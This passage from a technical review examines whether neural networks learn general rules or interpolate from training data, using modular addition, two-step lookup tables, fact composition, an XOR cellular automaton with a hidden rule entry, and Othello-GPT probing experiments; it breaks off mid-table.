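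Work on kernel regression makes it even harder to distinguish learning an algorithm from interpolating. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that kernel methods with a fixed similarity measure need a constant fraction of the modular table as training data, however large the table is. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) let the measure change. After each round of kernel regression, their method finds which combinations of inputs most affect the predictions and gives them more weight in the next round. It fitted the training data perfectly from the beginning, but on tables modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then jumped to 100%.

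The learned measure had the same wrap-round structure as the circle. Mallinar and colleagues give theoretical evidence that kernel regression with such a measure carries out the trigonometric algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. Standard kernel regression also learned the task easily when they supplied random features with that structure. In this task, a predictor can therefore both interpolate and follow the algorithm. Unlike the Connect-4 copier, it has to learn a measure of similarity that fits addition.

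These results were for random splits, so they don't establish what went wrong inside the square. One test would be to take a network that fails there and remove everything from its output except the main frequencies. If accuracy inside the square recovered, the network had learned the algorithm, but memorised terms were interfering with it. If accuracy stayed low, the network's calculation of the sum had itself failed where it had no training examples.

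## Two-step lookup tables and the reach of pattern matching

A network that fails inside a removed square of an addition table might rely on numerical neighbours, familiar column sums or something else. Chang and colleagues designed tasks in which the only kind of interpolation that can help is swapping equivalent fragments, which they call pattern matching. Before training, a program works out which test inputs pattern matching can reach.

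Their simplest task uses two lookup tables with random entries. The first table, $f_1$, turns the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ into a hidden state $b$. The second, $f_2$, turns $b$ and a third input into the answer:

$$t = f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3)$$

The training examples contain the three inputs and the answer, but never $b$. Because the entries are random, the tables have no numerical order or symmetry that a network could use.

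### Coverage in six rows

Here is the earlier example, in which AB and CD were interchangeable, with three more training rows:

| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
| A B E | 5 |
| C D E | 5 |
| A B F | 8 |
| C D F | 8 |
| A B G | 7 |
| A D E | 2 |

Two fragments in the same positions are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in training and give the same answer in every shared context, where a context is the rest of the input. AB and CD share the contexts E and F and agree in both, so they are equivalent for k = 1 and k = 2. AB and AD are not equivalent for any k, because they give different answers with E. No other pair of fragments in the table is equivalent.

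To find the coverage for a given k, the program builds a substitution graph, with a point for every possible input and a line between any two that differ by a swap of k-equivalent fragments. The k-coverage is the set of all inputs connected to a training input. For k = 2, CDG is still covered, through ABG, but ADG is not connected to any training input.

The answer to ADG is also undetermined. The training data include the output for AD's hidden state paired with E, but not with G, and in a random table one entry gives no information about another.

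Even the answer to CDG is not certain, because two different hidden states can agree by chance. With random tables over 50 tokens (the symbols that serve as inputs and outputs), any two pairs have a 1 in 50 chance of sharing a hidden state, and two different states have a 1 in 50 chance of agreeing in any one context. Bayes' rule then gives the following, if we ignore all other evidence:

| Shared contexts, all in agreement | Chance that the pairs share a hidden state |
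|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% |
| 2 | 98.1% |
| 3 | 99.96% |

The threshold k therefore measures how firmly the training data determine a covered answer.

### Results inside and outside coverage

Chang and colleagues used tables over 50 tokens, with 2,500 entries each, and restricted training to 70% of the entries in each table. This left about 61,000 possible inputs, from which they drew the training set. They trained GPT-2 networks from scratch and tested them on new combinations of the permitted entries. As a control, they tested inputs that needed at least one forbidden entry.

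With 5,000 training examples, every test input in the first group was already covered at k = 1, but in practice the networks needed more evidence than that. The researchers trained one network on 10,000 examples for 50,000 passes through the data, and grouped the test inputs by the highest k at which they were covered. Accuracy rose with k, and the inputs with the least evidence improved late in training. The calculation above partly explains this, since agreement in a single context leaves the answer close to a coin toss. On uncovered inputs, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50.

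Because the uncovered answers are undetermined, this failure is not evidence against a world model, and success on covered inputs is not evidence for one either. The uncovered inputs are a useful control, since a score well above 2% on them would have meant that the task contained a regularity the designers had missed.

The network's activations make the two explanations even harder to separate. When a network succeeded, the activations for pairs with the same hidden state clustered together at a particular layer and position, more tightly for inputs with higher k. Replacing these activations with those from a pair with a different hidden state changed the answer accordingly. Learning which fragments are interchangeable can therefore lead a network to represent and use the generator's hidden state.

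The logit lens, a common method of reading activations, missed these clusters. It treats an intermediate layer's activations as if they were the network's final output and checks which token they would produce. It identified the hidden state only after Chang and colleagues used the same table for both steps and added training examples that gave the first step's result. The logit lens's failure to find a state is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

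### How much data pattern matching needs

Chang and colleagues also prove how the amount of training data must grow for pattern matching to cover every new combination of permitted entries. A rough version of the argument, for $n$ tokens and $N$ random training examples, goes as follows:

1. Each of the $n^3$ possible inputs is in training with probability about $p = N/n^3$.
2. About $n$ pairs lead to each hidden state. Two such pairs both appear with a given third token with probability $p^2$, so on average they share $np^2$ contexts.
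3. When this average is small, the chance that they share at least $k$ contexts is roughly $(np^2)^k$.
4. Each pair needs a link to at least one of the $n$ others with the same state, so $n(np^2)^k$ must be about 1.

Solving for $p$ and multiplying by $n^3$ gives

$$N \approx n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}$$

The exponent is 2 for k = 1, 2.25 for k = 2, and approaches 2.5 as k grows. The theorem shows that this much data is enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that when k is at least 2, some two-step tasks cannot be covered with less.

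To measure the exponent, the researchers looked for the smallest training set that let a network exceed 99% accuracy on new combinations within 100 passes after it had fitted the training data. For token sets of 50 to 200, the exponent was 2.26 for their standard network, 2.13 for a smaller one and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion parameters, all within the predicted range. At 2.26, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data needed by about 4.8. A larger network did not reduce this growth, which suggests that the main limit was the evidence in the data.

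Chain-of-thought training, in which the networks write out intermediate results before the answer, lowered the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76 in a three-step version of the task. The written results reveal hidden states that the networks would otherwise have to infer from shared contexts.

### When one input matters twice

Pattern matching works much less well if $x_2$ also feeds directly into the second table, because two pairs with the same hidden state are then interchangeable only if they also have the same $x_2$. In the original task with 50 tokens, each pair shares its hidden state with about 50 others, but on average only about one of those also has the same $x_2$.

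GPT-2 did not fully generalise on this task in normal training, even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible inputs. Neither a network with 1.5 billion parameters nor Mamba, a different type of network, solved the problem. One GPT-2 reached 96% on unseen combinations after 36,000 passes, but its activations grouped inputs by hidden state and $x_2$ together rather than by hidden state alone.

A high score on unseen combinations therefore did not show that the network had recovered the generator's hidden state. The data also did not determine that state, since renaming the hidden states separately for each value of $x_2$ and adjusting the second table to match would leave every answer unchanged. Chain-of-thought removes this ambiguity by naming the state during training. It improved accuracy, but the networks still did not reach a perfect score, and their activations still depended partly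 on $x_2$.

### Two ways to generalise beyond coverage

A split can test for something more general than pattern matching only if it includes inputs that are outside coverage but still have determined answers. Chang and colleagues name two possible sources of such answers.

One is a property of a table, such as commutativity, meaning that the order of its inputs does not matter. Suppose the first table in the six-row example is commutative. BAG is uncovered, because B never comes first in training, but its answer must be 7, the same as for ABG. A fair test would withhold one order of each test pair and include many other pairs in both orders, so that the training data supports the assumption of commutativity. If the test inputs were inside coverage, a network could pass without learning the property.

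The other source is a shared operator, where two steps of a task use the same table. Training information about the table in one step then also applies to the other. Experiments that chain facts together test this.

### Facts learned singly

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on facts like "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and asked them for conclusions such as the year Barack's wife was born. The actual facts were random links between 2,000 invented entities, with 20 facts per entity.

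They reserved 5% of the 40,000 facts. Training included every fact on its own, plus 273,600 two-step combinations of the other 95% (the ordinary facts). One test used new combinations of ordinary facts, and another used combinations of reserved facts.

A combination of reserved facts has a determined answer if a fact holds wherever it is used, whereas an uncovered entry in a random table does not. The training data also fit a rule under which reserved facts are true but never combine, much as SCAN's training data left open whether "jump" combines like other verbs. But the ordinary facts here provide far more evidence for the general rule that facts combine than SCAN's three other verbs did for theirs.

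The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 updates, but by then it had scored at most 9.2% on new combinations of ordinary facts. After about 50 times as much training, it was nearly perfect on them, which is another case of grokking. It still scored zero on combinations of reserved facts, even after 2 million updates. Larger networks and larger sets of entities did not change this.

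A second task, comparison, had a different result. The facts gave attributes such as ages, and the network had to classify one entity as younger than, older than or the same age as another. After similarly long training, it also succeeded when both ages came from reserved facts.

### Why composition failed and comparison succeeded

Wang and colleagues traced the difference to where the network stored its facts. In the two-step task, the lower layers looked up the first fact and passed on the linking entity, here Michelle. The upper layers then looked up the second fact, so they needed their own copy of it. Storing a fact there helped during training only if the fact appeared as a second step, and the reserved facts never did.

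On the failed questions, the network's middle layers still held the correct linking entity and the second relation, but the network could not complete the second lookup. For comparison questions, it looked up both ages in parallel in its lower layers, so a single copy of each fact was enough.

In a harder comparison task, Wang and colleagues withheld some entities' values from training entirely. The training data did include some comparisons between these entities and ones whose values were in training, which limited what the missing values could be. The network scored 99.3% on comparisons between two entities with withheld values, where guessing would give 33.3%, and could also name most of those values. An entry that never appears in training can therefore still have a determined answer if other examples constrain it, which is not possible in a random table.

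### Using the same layers twice

If the problem is the missing second copy, a network that uses the same layers for both lookups should avoid it. Wang and colleagues found that sharing weights between the lower and upper halves let the network combine reserved facts, though it learned this slowly.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and tested the two steps separately. Their looped network passes its activations through the same four layers twice.

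| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 100% | 100% |
| Reserved | Ordinary | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Ordinary | Reserved | Near chance | 97% |
| Reserved | Reserved | Near chance | 84% |

Fragment swapping could explain the standard network's results. In the single facts, "Barack's wife" and "Craig's sister" both refer to Michelle. If training includes the birth year of Craig's sister, a learner can swap the phrases and give the birth year of Barack's wife, even if the fact about Barack was reserved. But if Michelle's birth year is the reserved fact, no training combination uses it, so the learner has nothing to swap. Swapping could also explain the success on comparisons, because a learner can replace an entity with another of the same age.

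The looped network's results are harder to explain by swapping, since it also succeeds when the second fact is reserved. However, using the same layers twice builds in much of the assumption that both steps draw on the same facts. The result shows that a network can combine facts it has learned only separately when its architecture encourages this, but not that a standard network would learn to do so. The looped network also did less well in other settings. It scored 66% on Wikidata facts written as ordinary sentences when both facts were reserved.

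Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by giving the upper layers of a standard network extra training on the reserved facts, presented as activations instead of words. The training included no two-step questions, but scores on both failing groups rose substantially. This supports the idea that the upper layers had lacked the facts in a form they could use.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast between looped and standard networks. A standard eight-layer network never scored above zero on reserved facts, while a looped one with the same amount of computation succeeded. The looped network succeeded only after it had become almost perfect on new combinations of ordinary facts, so researchers who stopped training at that point could have wrongly concluded that it had failed. With more loops, networks could also chain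 more facts than they had in training, although too many loops made the answers worse.

Dependence on a step's position also occurs in tasks that don't involve facts. Pruthi and colleagues tested networks on sequences of string operations and found that accuracy fell as the operations' positions and neighbours became less like those in training. Accuracy fell even when the networks wrote out each intermediate result. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that success on the second step depends on seeing particular kinds of combination in training.

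However, late success does not prove that a network uses a two-step calculation. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that a network that has grokked does not necessarily use a two-step circuit, and that a network can acquire one without grokking.

### Passing without taking two steps

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, withheld every two-step question from training. The training data contained only single facts, such as "a leads to b" and "b leads to c", and the networks failed when asked where two steps from a would lead. Lin and colleagues suggest that nothing in training had taught the networks to treat b as the same thing whether it was an answer or an input, so they added examples in which the input b gives the output b.

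In the simplest version of the task, where each starting entity leads to only one linking entity, accuracy on two-step questions then rose to nearly 100%. But a much simpler model also did well. It gives each input token a fixed set of scores for the possible answers and adds up the scores, so it cannot look up b and then use b to look up c.

The added examples make this shortcut possible. The model learns high scores for both b and c when the input is b. It must also score b highly when the input is a, and training favours solutions in which a and b have similar scores, so c also gets a high score when the input is a. The second relation then favours final answers over linking entities, and the model chooses c. This is interpolation, with similarity measured by the learned scores. GPT-2's output scores had a similar structure.

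Accuracy fell for the simple model and for standard transformers as the researchers increased the number of linking entities per starting entity from one to nine. When a starting entity has several linking entities, associating it directly with its possible answers no longer identifies the right one. A two-step test should therefore give each starting entity many linking entities and include the score-adding model as an interpolation baseline. Wang and colleagues' task had 20 facts per entity, so this shortcut is less likely to explain success there.

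## An XOR cellular automaton with one rule entry hidden

No learner can recover an entry missing from a random lookup table, because no other training answer depends on it. Gray hid an entry that later training answers do depend on. The network gets no feedback on the entry itself, but a wrong guess causes errors elsewhere. Under this rule, a guess based on similar training cases is also likely to be wrong.

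The task is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update at once. In the main version, each cell's next value depends on the cell and its two neighbours, so the rule is a table with eight entries. The rule, called Rule 150, is the XOR of the three cells, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose the hidden pattern is 111:

| Pattern | Next value | Cells that differ from 111 |
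|---|---|---|
| 111 (hidden) | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 010 | 1 | 2 |
| 001 | 1 | 2 |
| 000 | 0 | 3 |

The three patterns closest to 111 all give 0, so a method that copies its nearest neighbours answers 0, which is wrong. Including more distant patterns does not help, since all seven together vote four to three for 0. If a method gives weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ to patterns that differ in one, two and three cells, the vote for 0 exceeds the vote for 1 by

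$$3w_1 - 3w_2 + w_3$$

This cannot be negative if closer patterns get at least as much weight as distant ones. The same holds whichever entry is hidden, because changing any one cell reverses the XOR. Gray proves similar results for kernel regression with the usual bell-shaped weights, and for decision trees and random forests (collections of trees).

### How later steps reveal the entry

Gray trained two-layer transformers on 20,000 random rows of 101 cells. The network predicts the next row, takes its own prediction as the new input, and continues for four steps. At every step, the training error ignores each cell whose true pattern was the hidden one. The following example shows seven cells in a row of zeros, with 111 hidden:

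| | Network has 111 → 1 (right) | Network has 111 → 0 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| After one step | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 |
| After two steps | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 |

After one step, the two versions differ only in the middle cell, which the training error excludes. After two steps, they differ in three cells. The training error includes all three because none of their true patterns (101, 010 and 101) is the hidden one. Training can therefore correct the hidden entry through its effects on later steps. We call this indirect supervision.

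How well this works depends on what the network passes from one step to the next. In soft unrolling, it passes its predicted probabilities, so a small change to a hidden prediction slightly changes the later error. In hard unrolling, it first rounds each prediction to 0 or 1, so training has to approximate the effect of a small change. Without unrolling, the network predicts only one step and gets no indirect supervision.

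### Checking that the answer is determined

*An evolutionary approach to the identification of Cellular Automata* (2015) defines the set of all rules that fit a partial observation of an automaton. The observation determines a hidden answer if every rule in that set gives the same answer. With 111 hidden and only one step observed, two three-cell rules fit, Rule 150 and a rule that gives 1 only when exactly one of the three cells is 1. The two-step example above excludes the second rule if the same table applies to every cell at every step.

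Gray's equation solver treats the hidden outputs as unknown bits and uses later visible cells as equations. With this method, the outputs were undetermined after one step and fully determined after two, which supply about 31 equations for 12.5 unknowns.

*Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times* (Elser, 2020) describes a program that works from even less information. It recovers the whole rule, and the rows in between, from a single example of a row and its state several steps later. The reconstruction is unique if the rows up to the last step contain every possible pattern. A neural network may still fail to recover the rule. Elser cites one that was trained on millions of examples from another automaton, the Game of Life, but never fully learned to predict more than one step ahead.

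### Which fit a network prefers

With only one step observed, the network's inductive bias determines which of the two rules it learns. Abbe and colleagues study such cases as "generalization on the unseen", in which training covers every input in one region and the test uses only inputs outside it. They write the bits 0 and 1 as 1 and −1, which turns XOR into multiplication. Any function of the bits is then a sum of products, and its degree is the number of bits in its largest product.

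The minimum-degree interpolator is the function that fits the training data with as little weight as possible on the largest products, then on the next largest, and so on. Abbe and colleagues prove that some simple models learn this function or come close to it. One is the random features model, a network whose hidden layer keeps its random starting weights. The result for this model applies when the answer depends on only a few of many input bits.

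For Rule 150, the right answer is $x_1x_2x_3$. Let $p = (p_1, p_2, p_3)$ be the hidden pattern. The product $(1+p_1x_1)(1+p_2x_2)(1+p_3x_3)$ equals 8 at $p$ and 0 at the other seven patterns, where at least one factor is zero. Every function that fits the visible patterns therefore has the form

$$x_1x_2x_3 + c\,(1+p_1x_1)(1+p_2x_2)(1+p_3x_3)$$

for some number $c$. Multiplying out gives $x_1x_2x_3$ a coefficient of $1 + c\,p_1p_2p_3$, which is zero when $c = -p_1p_2p_3$. The lowest-degree fit is therefore

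$$x_1x_2x_3 - p_1p_2p_3(1+p_1x_1)(1+p_2x_2)(1+p_3x_3)$$

At $p$, this equals $p_1p_2p_3 - 8p_1p_2p_3 = -7p_1p_2p_3$, which is −7 times the right answer. For example, when the hidden pattern is 111, the fit is $1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$, which gives 7 where the right answer is −1. A network with this preference would predict the wrong value for the hidden entry, just as the similarity methods do.

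The network could get the sign at $p$ wrong even if it followed the preference only partly. If it keeps a share $\alpha$ of the $x_1x_2x_3$ term, its output at $p$ is $8\alpha - 7$ times the right answer, so the sign is right only if $\alpha$ is above 7/8.

Abbe and colleagues ran a close equivalent of this test. They trained a transformer on a sum of 15 three-bit products and withheld all inputs in which the first three bits were −1. The trained model put almost no weight on the product of those three bits. But Lintilhac (2026) notes in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* that the evidence that transformers prefer low degree came only from experiments and from much simpler architectures.

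*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) gives a related reason to expect the wrong answer. It proves that randomly initialised transformers tend to compute functions whose output seldom changes when one input bit flips, and reports that this bias persists after training. However, the proof is for long inputs, and each of Gray's outputs depends on only three cells.

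The preference for low degree can fail when inputs are not bits. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, trained a transformer to multiply $x_1$ and $x_2$, which could each be −1, 0 or 1, on examples where at least one of them was 1. The lowest-degree fit is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, but the network came very close to

$$\frac{x_1x_2 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1^2x_2^2 - x_1^2 - x_2^2}{2}$$

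This function has degree 4, but for these inputs it equals the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The network may therefore still have preferred a simple function, but by some measure other than degree. When both inputs are −1, this function gives −1, the lowest-degree fit gives −3, and the correct answer is 1.

The prediction for Rule 150 is most reliable when the model is trained on a single step. Under soft unrolling, later steps take probabilities instead of bits as inputs, and errors at those steps also provide evidence against the lowest-degree fit.

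### Results

Gray also tested Rule D, which combines five cells and has 32 patterns, eight of them hidden. These are the main results:

| Rule | Training | Accuracy on hidden patterns | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 150 | Soft unrolling, 50 passes | 10.6% | 8 of 80 |
| Rule 150 | Soft unrolling, 220 passes | 71.5% | 47 of 60 |
| Rule D | Soft unrolling | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Rule D | Hard unrolling | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
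| Rule D | Single step | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |

Always giving the hidden patterns' most common output would score 62.5%, so the 63.1% for single-step training doesn't count as partial success. The rule and the hidden patterns were the same in all three Rule D experiments, so the rise to 96.7% must come from the later steps. This rise is weaker evidence against interpolation than a similar result on pure XOR would be, because the proof that similarity misleads applies only to pure XOR.

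Hard unrolling also gives the network later steps to learn from, but only one of the ten runs succeeded. Even when the training data determine the answer, the training method may rarely find it.

On Rule 150, accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near 0% until the network predicted about 85% of visible cells correctly, and then rose sharply. The early scores fit the prediction that networks first prefer the wrong entry. Gray attributes the delay to the network's many early mistakes on visible patterns, which obscure the errors that come from the hidden one.

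Gray also argues that Rule D is easier because it has 24 visible patterns, compared with seven for Rule 150. Hiding more of Rule D's patterns did make learning harder, and performance dropped suddenly between 44% and 50% hidden.

### What chance would give

The hidden entry of Rule 150 is a single bit, so a network that guessed at random would be right in half of all runs. One success therefore at most doubles the odds that a network has learned the rule rather than guessed. Many runs give stronger evidence, because the probability of getting 47 or more successes in 60 runs by random guessing is about six in a million.

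A coin toss is also too high a baseline here, since only 8 of the 80 shorter runs succeeded. Networks seem to be biased toward the wrong entry until the later steps correct them.

The similarity methods' 0% is less impressive than it looks, because a predictor that ignored the pattern and always gave the most common visible output would also score 0%. Rule 150 outputs 0 and 1 equally often, so hiding one entry leaves the opposite output in the majority.

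*Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates* (2013) calls this kind of result "anti-learning" and notes that reversing a reliably wrong model's answers makes it useful. Neural networks can show the same effect. In *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020), a network scored above 90% on data built from XORs when the researchers withheld large blocks, but well below 50% when they withheld one example at a time.

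Reversing the nearest neighbour's answer would get every entry of Rule 150 right. Gray's split therefore rules out copying the answer from a similar case, but not reversing it. A learner could find this strategy without any later steps, because the seven visible patterns include nine pairs that differ in one cell, and the answers differ in every pair. But a network that had learned that changing any cell reverses the answer would have learned most of the rule, since that is nearly a definition of XOR.

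### How the runs were chosen

Gray counted a run as successful if it scored at least 70% on the hidden pattern. A network that applied one fixed table to every cell would score either 0% or 100%. The 60 longer runs averaged 71.5% overall, so the 47 successful ones averaged at most about 91%. Many of these networks must have given different answers for the same three-cell pattern, depending on its position or surroundings, so they had not learned a fixed eight-entry rule.

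The 60 longer runs covered only the six patterns that had failed at first. This choice does not favour easy patterns, but the rise from 8 of 80 to 47 of 60 is measured across different sets of patterns.

Gray examined the networks' workings most closely in only two runs, both with perfect scores, by fitting a polynomial to the networks' outputs. The polynomial had large coefficients on products of cells, as XOR requires. However, a polynomial with eight coefficients can reproduce any eight-entry table exactly, so the fit confirms that the networks had all eight entries right but gives little evidence of how they computed them.

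Gray also reports that, for two of the eight patterns, some runs settled on a consistent alternative rule. This is surprising if two steps determine the answer. Soft unrolling may allow the network to learn a code. For example, it could output 0.4, which counts as 0, for a hidden cell and then treat 0.4 as 1 in the next step. The training error excludes the hidden cell, so this would not increase the error. On this explanation, the data determine the entry only if the network has to pass on ordinary bits.

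### What the proof covers

The proof that similarity fails applies to the raw cells and, for patterns at the same position in the row, to the network's first encoding of them. There, every changed cell adds the same distance, so the three closest patterns remain the closest.

The proof does not cover what happens after the network has combined the cells. Gray found that random forests could predict the hidden answers with 94% to 100% accuracy from the activations after the transformer's layers, so similarity is no longer misleading there. Gray argues that the network must have computed XOR to create these activations. This is reasonable, since random forests given the original cells over several time steps scored at most 0.4% on the hidden pattern.

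The result rules out interpolation with a fixed similarity measure, but not with one that the network learned from the later steps. In modular addition, too, kernel regression with a learned measure could carry out the general algorithm, so interpolation and a learned world model may not be competing explanations here.

### Chains of two operators

A second experiment tested whether networks could recover a missing combination without special unrolling. The network reads five numbers. The first three are inputs to two unknown operators, and the fourth is the result. For example, 12, 10, 3 and 7 fit XOR followed by OR, because 12 XOR 10 is 6 and 6 OR 3 is 7. The network has to name the operators and apply them again with the fifth number in place of the third. If the fifth number is 8, it should write that 12 XOR 10 is 6 and 6 OR 8 is 14.

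The seven operators form 49 ordered pairs. Gray withheld one pair at a time and trained on the other 48, so each operator still appeared in many other pairs. The transformers averaged 41.8% across the 49 withheld pairs, compared with 4.3% for kernel regression and 0% for nearest neighbour. Guessing among 49 pairs would be right about 2% of the time.

If the nearest-neighbour method copied a whole operator pair from a training example, it could not have produced the withheld pair and was bound to score 0%. A fairer baseline would predict the two operators separately and combine them. The transformers seemed to identify the operators separately. When Gray changed the numbers that revealed one operator, the transformers usually changed their answer for that operator and kept the other.

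A program called Learned Tables is a more demanding comparison. It works out each operator's truth table from the training examples, then tries every pair. It scored at least 99% on the seven withheld pairs for which Gray lists its results, so the training data contained nearly all the information needed. The transformers scored between 11.6% and 73.2% on the same seven pairs, although they scored 88% to 94% on familiar pairs.

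For each network, Gray picked the training checkpoint that did best on an evaluation set, then measured the final score on separate examples. If the evaluation set included the withheld pair, Gray picked checkpoints using answers that were meant to stay hidden, and the scores are somewhat too high.

When the networks had to give only the operators' names, without writing out the intermediate results, their average score on the pair XOR and OR fell from 73.2% to 29.1%. Replacing the names with arbitrary letters made little difference on most pairs.

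### From "can" to "usually does"

A few clear successes are enough to show that a transformer can learn an entry on which it received no direct feedback, so the 13 failed runs out of 60 do not refute that claim. Gray also constructs by hand a transformer block that carries out any three-cell rule, which shows that the architecture can represent the answer.

How often networks learned this way depended heavily on training length, unrolling and the number of visible patterns. Language models usually train on recorded text instead of feeding predicted probabilities back into themselves, so the operator chains resemble their training more closely than the automaton does. In the operator chains, performance was far less reliable on the withheld pairs than on familiar ones.

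Language models learn from indirect evidence in ordinary text. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tested this for 15 grammatical patterns and five models. For each pattern, the researchers filtered out the sentences that showed it directly, then removed the 60,000 remaining sentences that seemed to influence it most. After retraining, accuracy on the pattern always fell more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences. But similar sentences may well have favored the right answer, so these results cannot rule out interpolation, whereas the XOR task rules it out for similarity between the original cells.

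## Othello and chess: withheld openings and unusual positions

Gray's networks received every cell of the row as input, whereas the network in the best-known experiment on world models never sees the state. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello and had it predict a legal next move.

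In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, even if they were placed many moves earlier. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one per playable square, and nothing in the input showed which squares were neighbours.

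After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time on new games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network's activations encode the board. In the best layer, nonlinear probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. They also edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, and compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of mismatches per position was 2.68 without the edits and 0.12 with them. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Recall cannot explain the result on unreachable boards, because no stored game contains one.

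### What the withheld opening rules out

In Othello, Black has four possible first moves: C5, D6, E3 and F4. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games that never began with C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate was 0.02%. Even if only a quarter of the test games began with C5, the error rate on those games was at most about 0.1%.

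This control rules out recall of continuations seen in training, as Freeborn says, but the random split had nearly done so already. There are almost 2 billion ways to play the first 12 moves, so by move 12 most test games differ from all 20 million training games. Withholding C5 goes further, because a method that looks for the training game with the longest identical beginning finds no match at all. Fragment swapping, as Chang and colleagues define it, also fails, because no training game shows what an opening C5 is equivalent to.

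The control is much weaker against a network that recombines local patterns. Reflecting the starting position in either long diagonal leaves it unchanged, so the four openings are mirror images or half-turns of one another. Swapping the letter and number of every move turns any C5 game into a legal E3 game (C5, C6 becomes E3, F3), so the kept branches of the game tree include an equivalent of every withheld game. The training games were only a tiny sample of those branches, but a network that learned which symbols correspond could apply what it had learned about E3 openings to C5 openings.

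Different move orders can also lead to the same board. For example, the sequences C5 C6 D6 and D6 C6 C5 give identical positions. If both players move at random, one in 12 games that open with C5 reaches a position from a kept branch this way at its third move. Li and colleagues acknowledge that boards can recur, but point out that the network receives only moves as input.

The second of those move orders also contains the flip that begins every C5 game, with D5 trapped between C5 and E5. There are only 960 such patterns, counting each possible combination of playable square, direction and number of trapped discs. Since 20 million games contain over a billion moves, training data without C5 openings probably still included nearly all the patterns many times. A network that tracked the board correctly and had memorised all 960 would never choose an illegal move in any branch.

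### Splits that would be harder

A split aimed at local patterns would have to withhold something other than an opening. Here are three possibilities:

| What training lacks | What could still succeed without a general rule | Is the answer determined? |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions, by any move order | Local patterns learned in other positions | Yes, if the same rules apply in every position |
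| One trapping pattern, such as a move on C3 that traps exactly three discs below it | Interpolation between shorter and longer lines | Yes, if the same rule holds for all squares, directions and lengths |
| All moves in one corner of the board | Very little | No, because nothing shows which unseen symbol belongs to which square |

The pattern split comes closest to meeting both requirements, but it is easy to build wrongly. If the designer removes only the games in which a player used the pattern, the remaining games will include positions where the move was available but never played. Since the generator picks at random among legal moves, this is evidence that the move is illegal. So the designer has to remove every game in which the pattern arises, even if no player used it.

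The C5 control has a mild form of the same flaw. Its training games suggest that C5 is not a legal first move, but the test scores only the network's top choice, so it does not detect whether the network learned this.

A corner split could be made fairer by keeping moves on every square and removing only games in which a line of discs inside the corner could be trapped. The network could then learn where each square is, and the answers would be determined under the same assumption as in the pattern split.

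### Reading and editing the board

Most later work on Othello has examined the inside of the network instead of changing the split. Linear probes trained to classify the squares of Othello-GPT's board as black, white or empty had reached only about 75% accuracy. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that accuracy rises to 99.6% when the probes are trained to predict "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player to move.

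Labelling Othello discs by colour (black or white) gives the same information as labelling them by ownership (mine or yours) once you know whose turn it is. But "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so converting ownership to colour requires an XOR, which a linear probe cannot compute. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong variables.

Nanda and colleagues also changed a disc's owner by adding a fixed vector to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked how much of the probe's accuracy could come from a board on which discs never change colour. The linear probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the network must have computed most of the flips.

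In the second half of games, however, the network often identified the legal moves before the layer where the whole board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler methods may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and more of them are legal. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it seems to use both the board and simpler methods. A test could score early and late positions separately so that easy endgames don't hide failures in earlier positions.

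Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested how the rules affect what can be edited. They trained identical networks on standard Othello and three simplified games, then flipped single discs. Their edit index runs from −1, if the predictions still match the original board, to +1, if they match the edited one. These are the results for edits along the linear probe's directions:

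| Where a disc may go | Do discs flip? | Edit index |
|---|---|---|
| Where it traps opposing discs | Yes | +0.82 |
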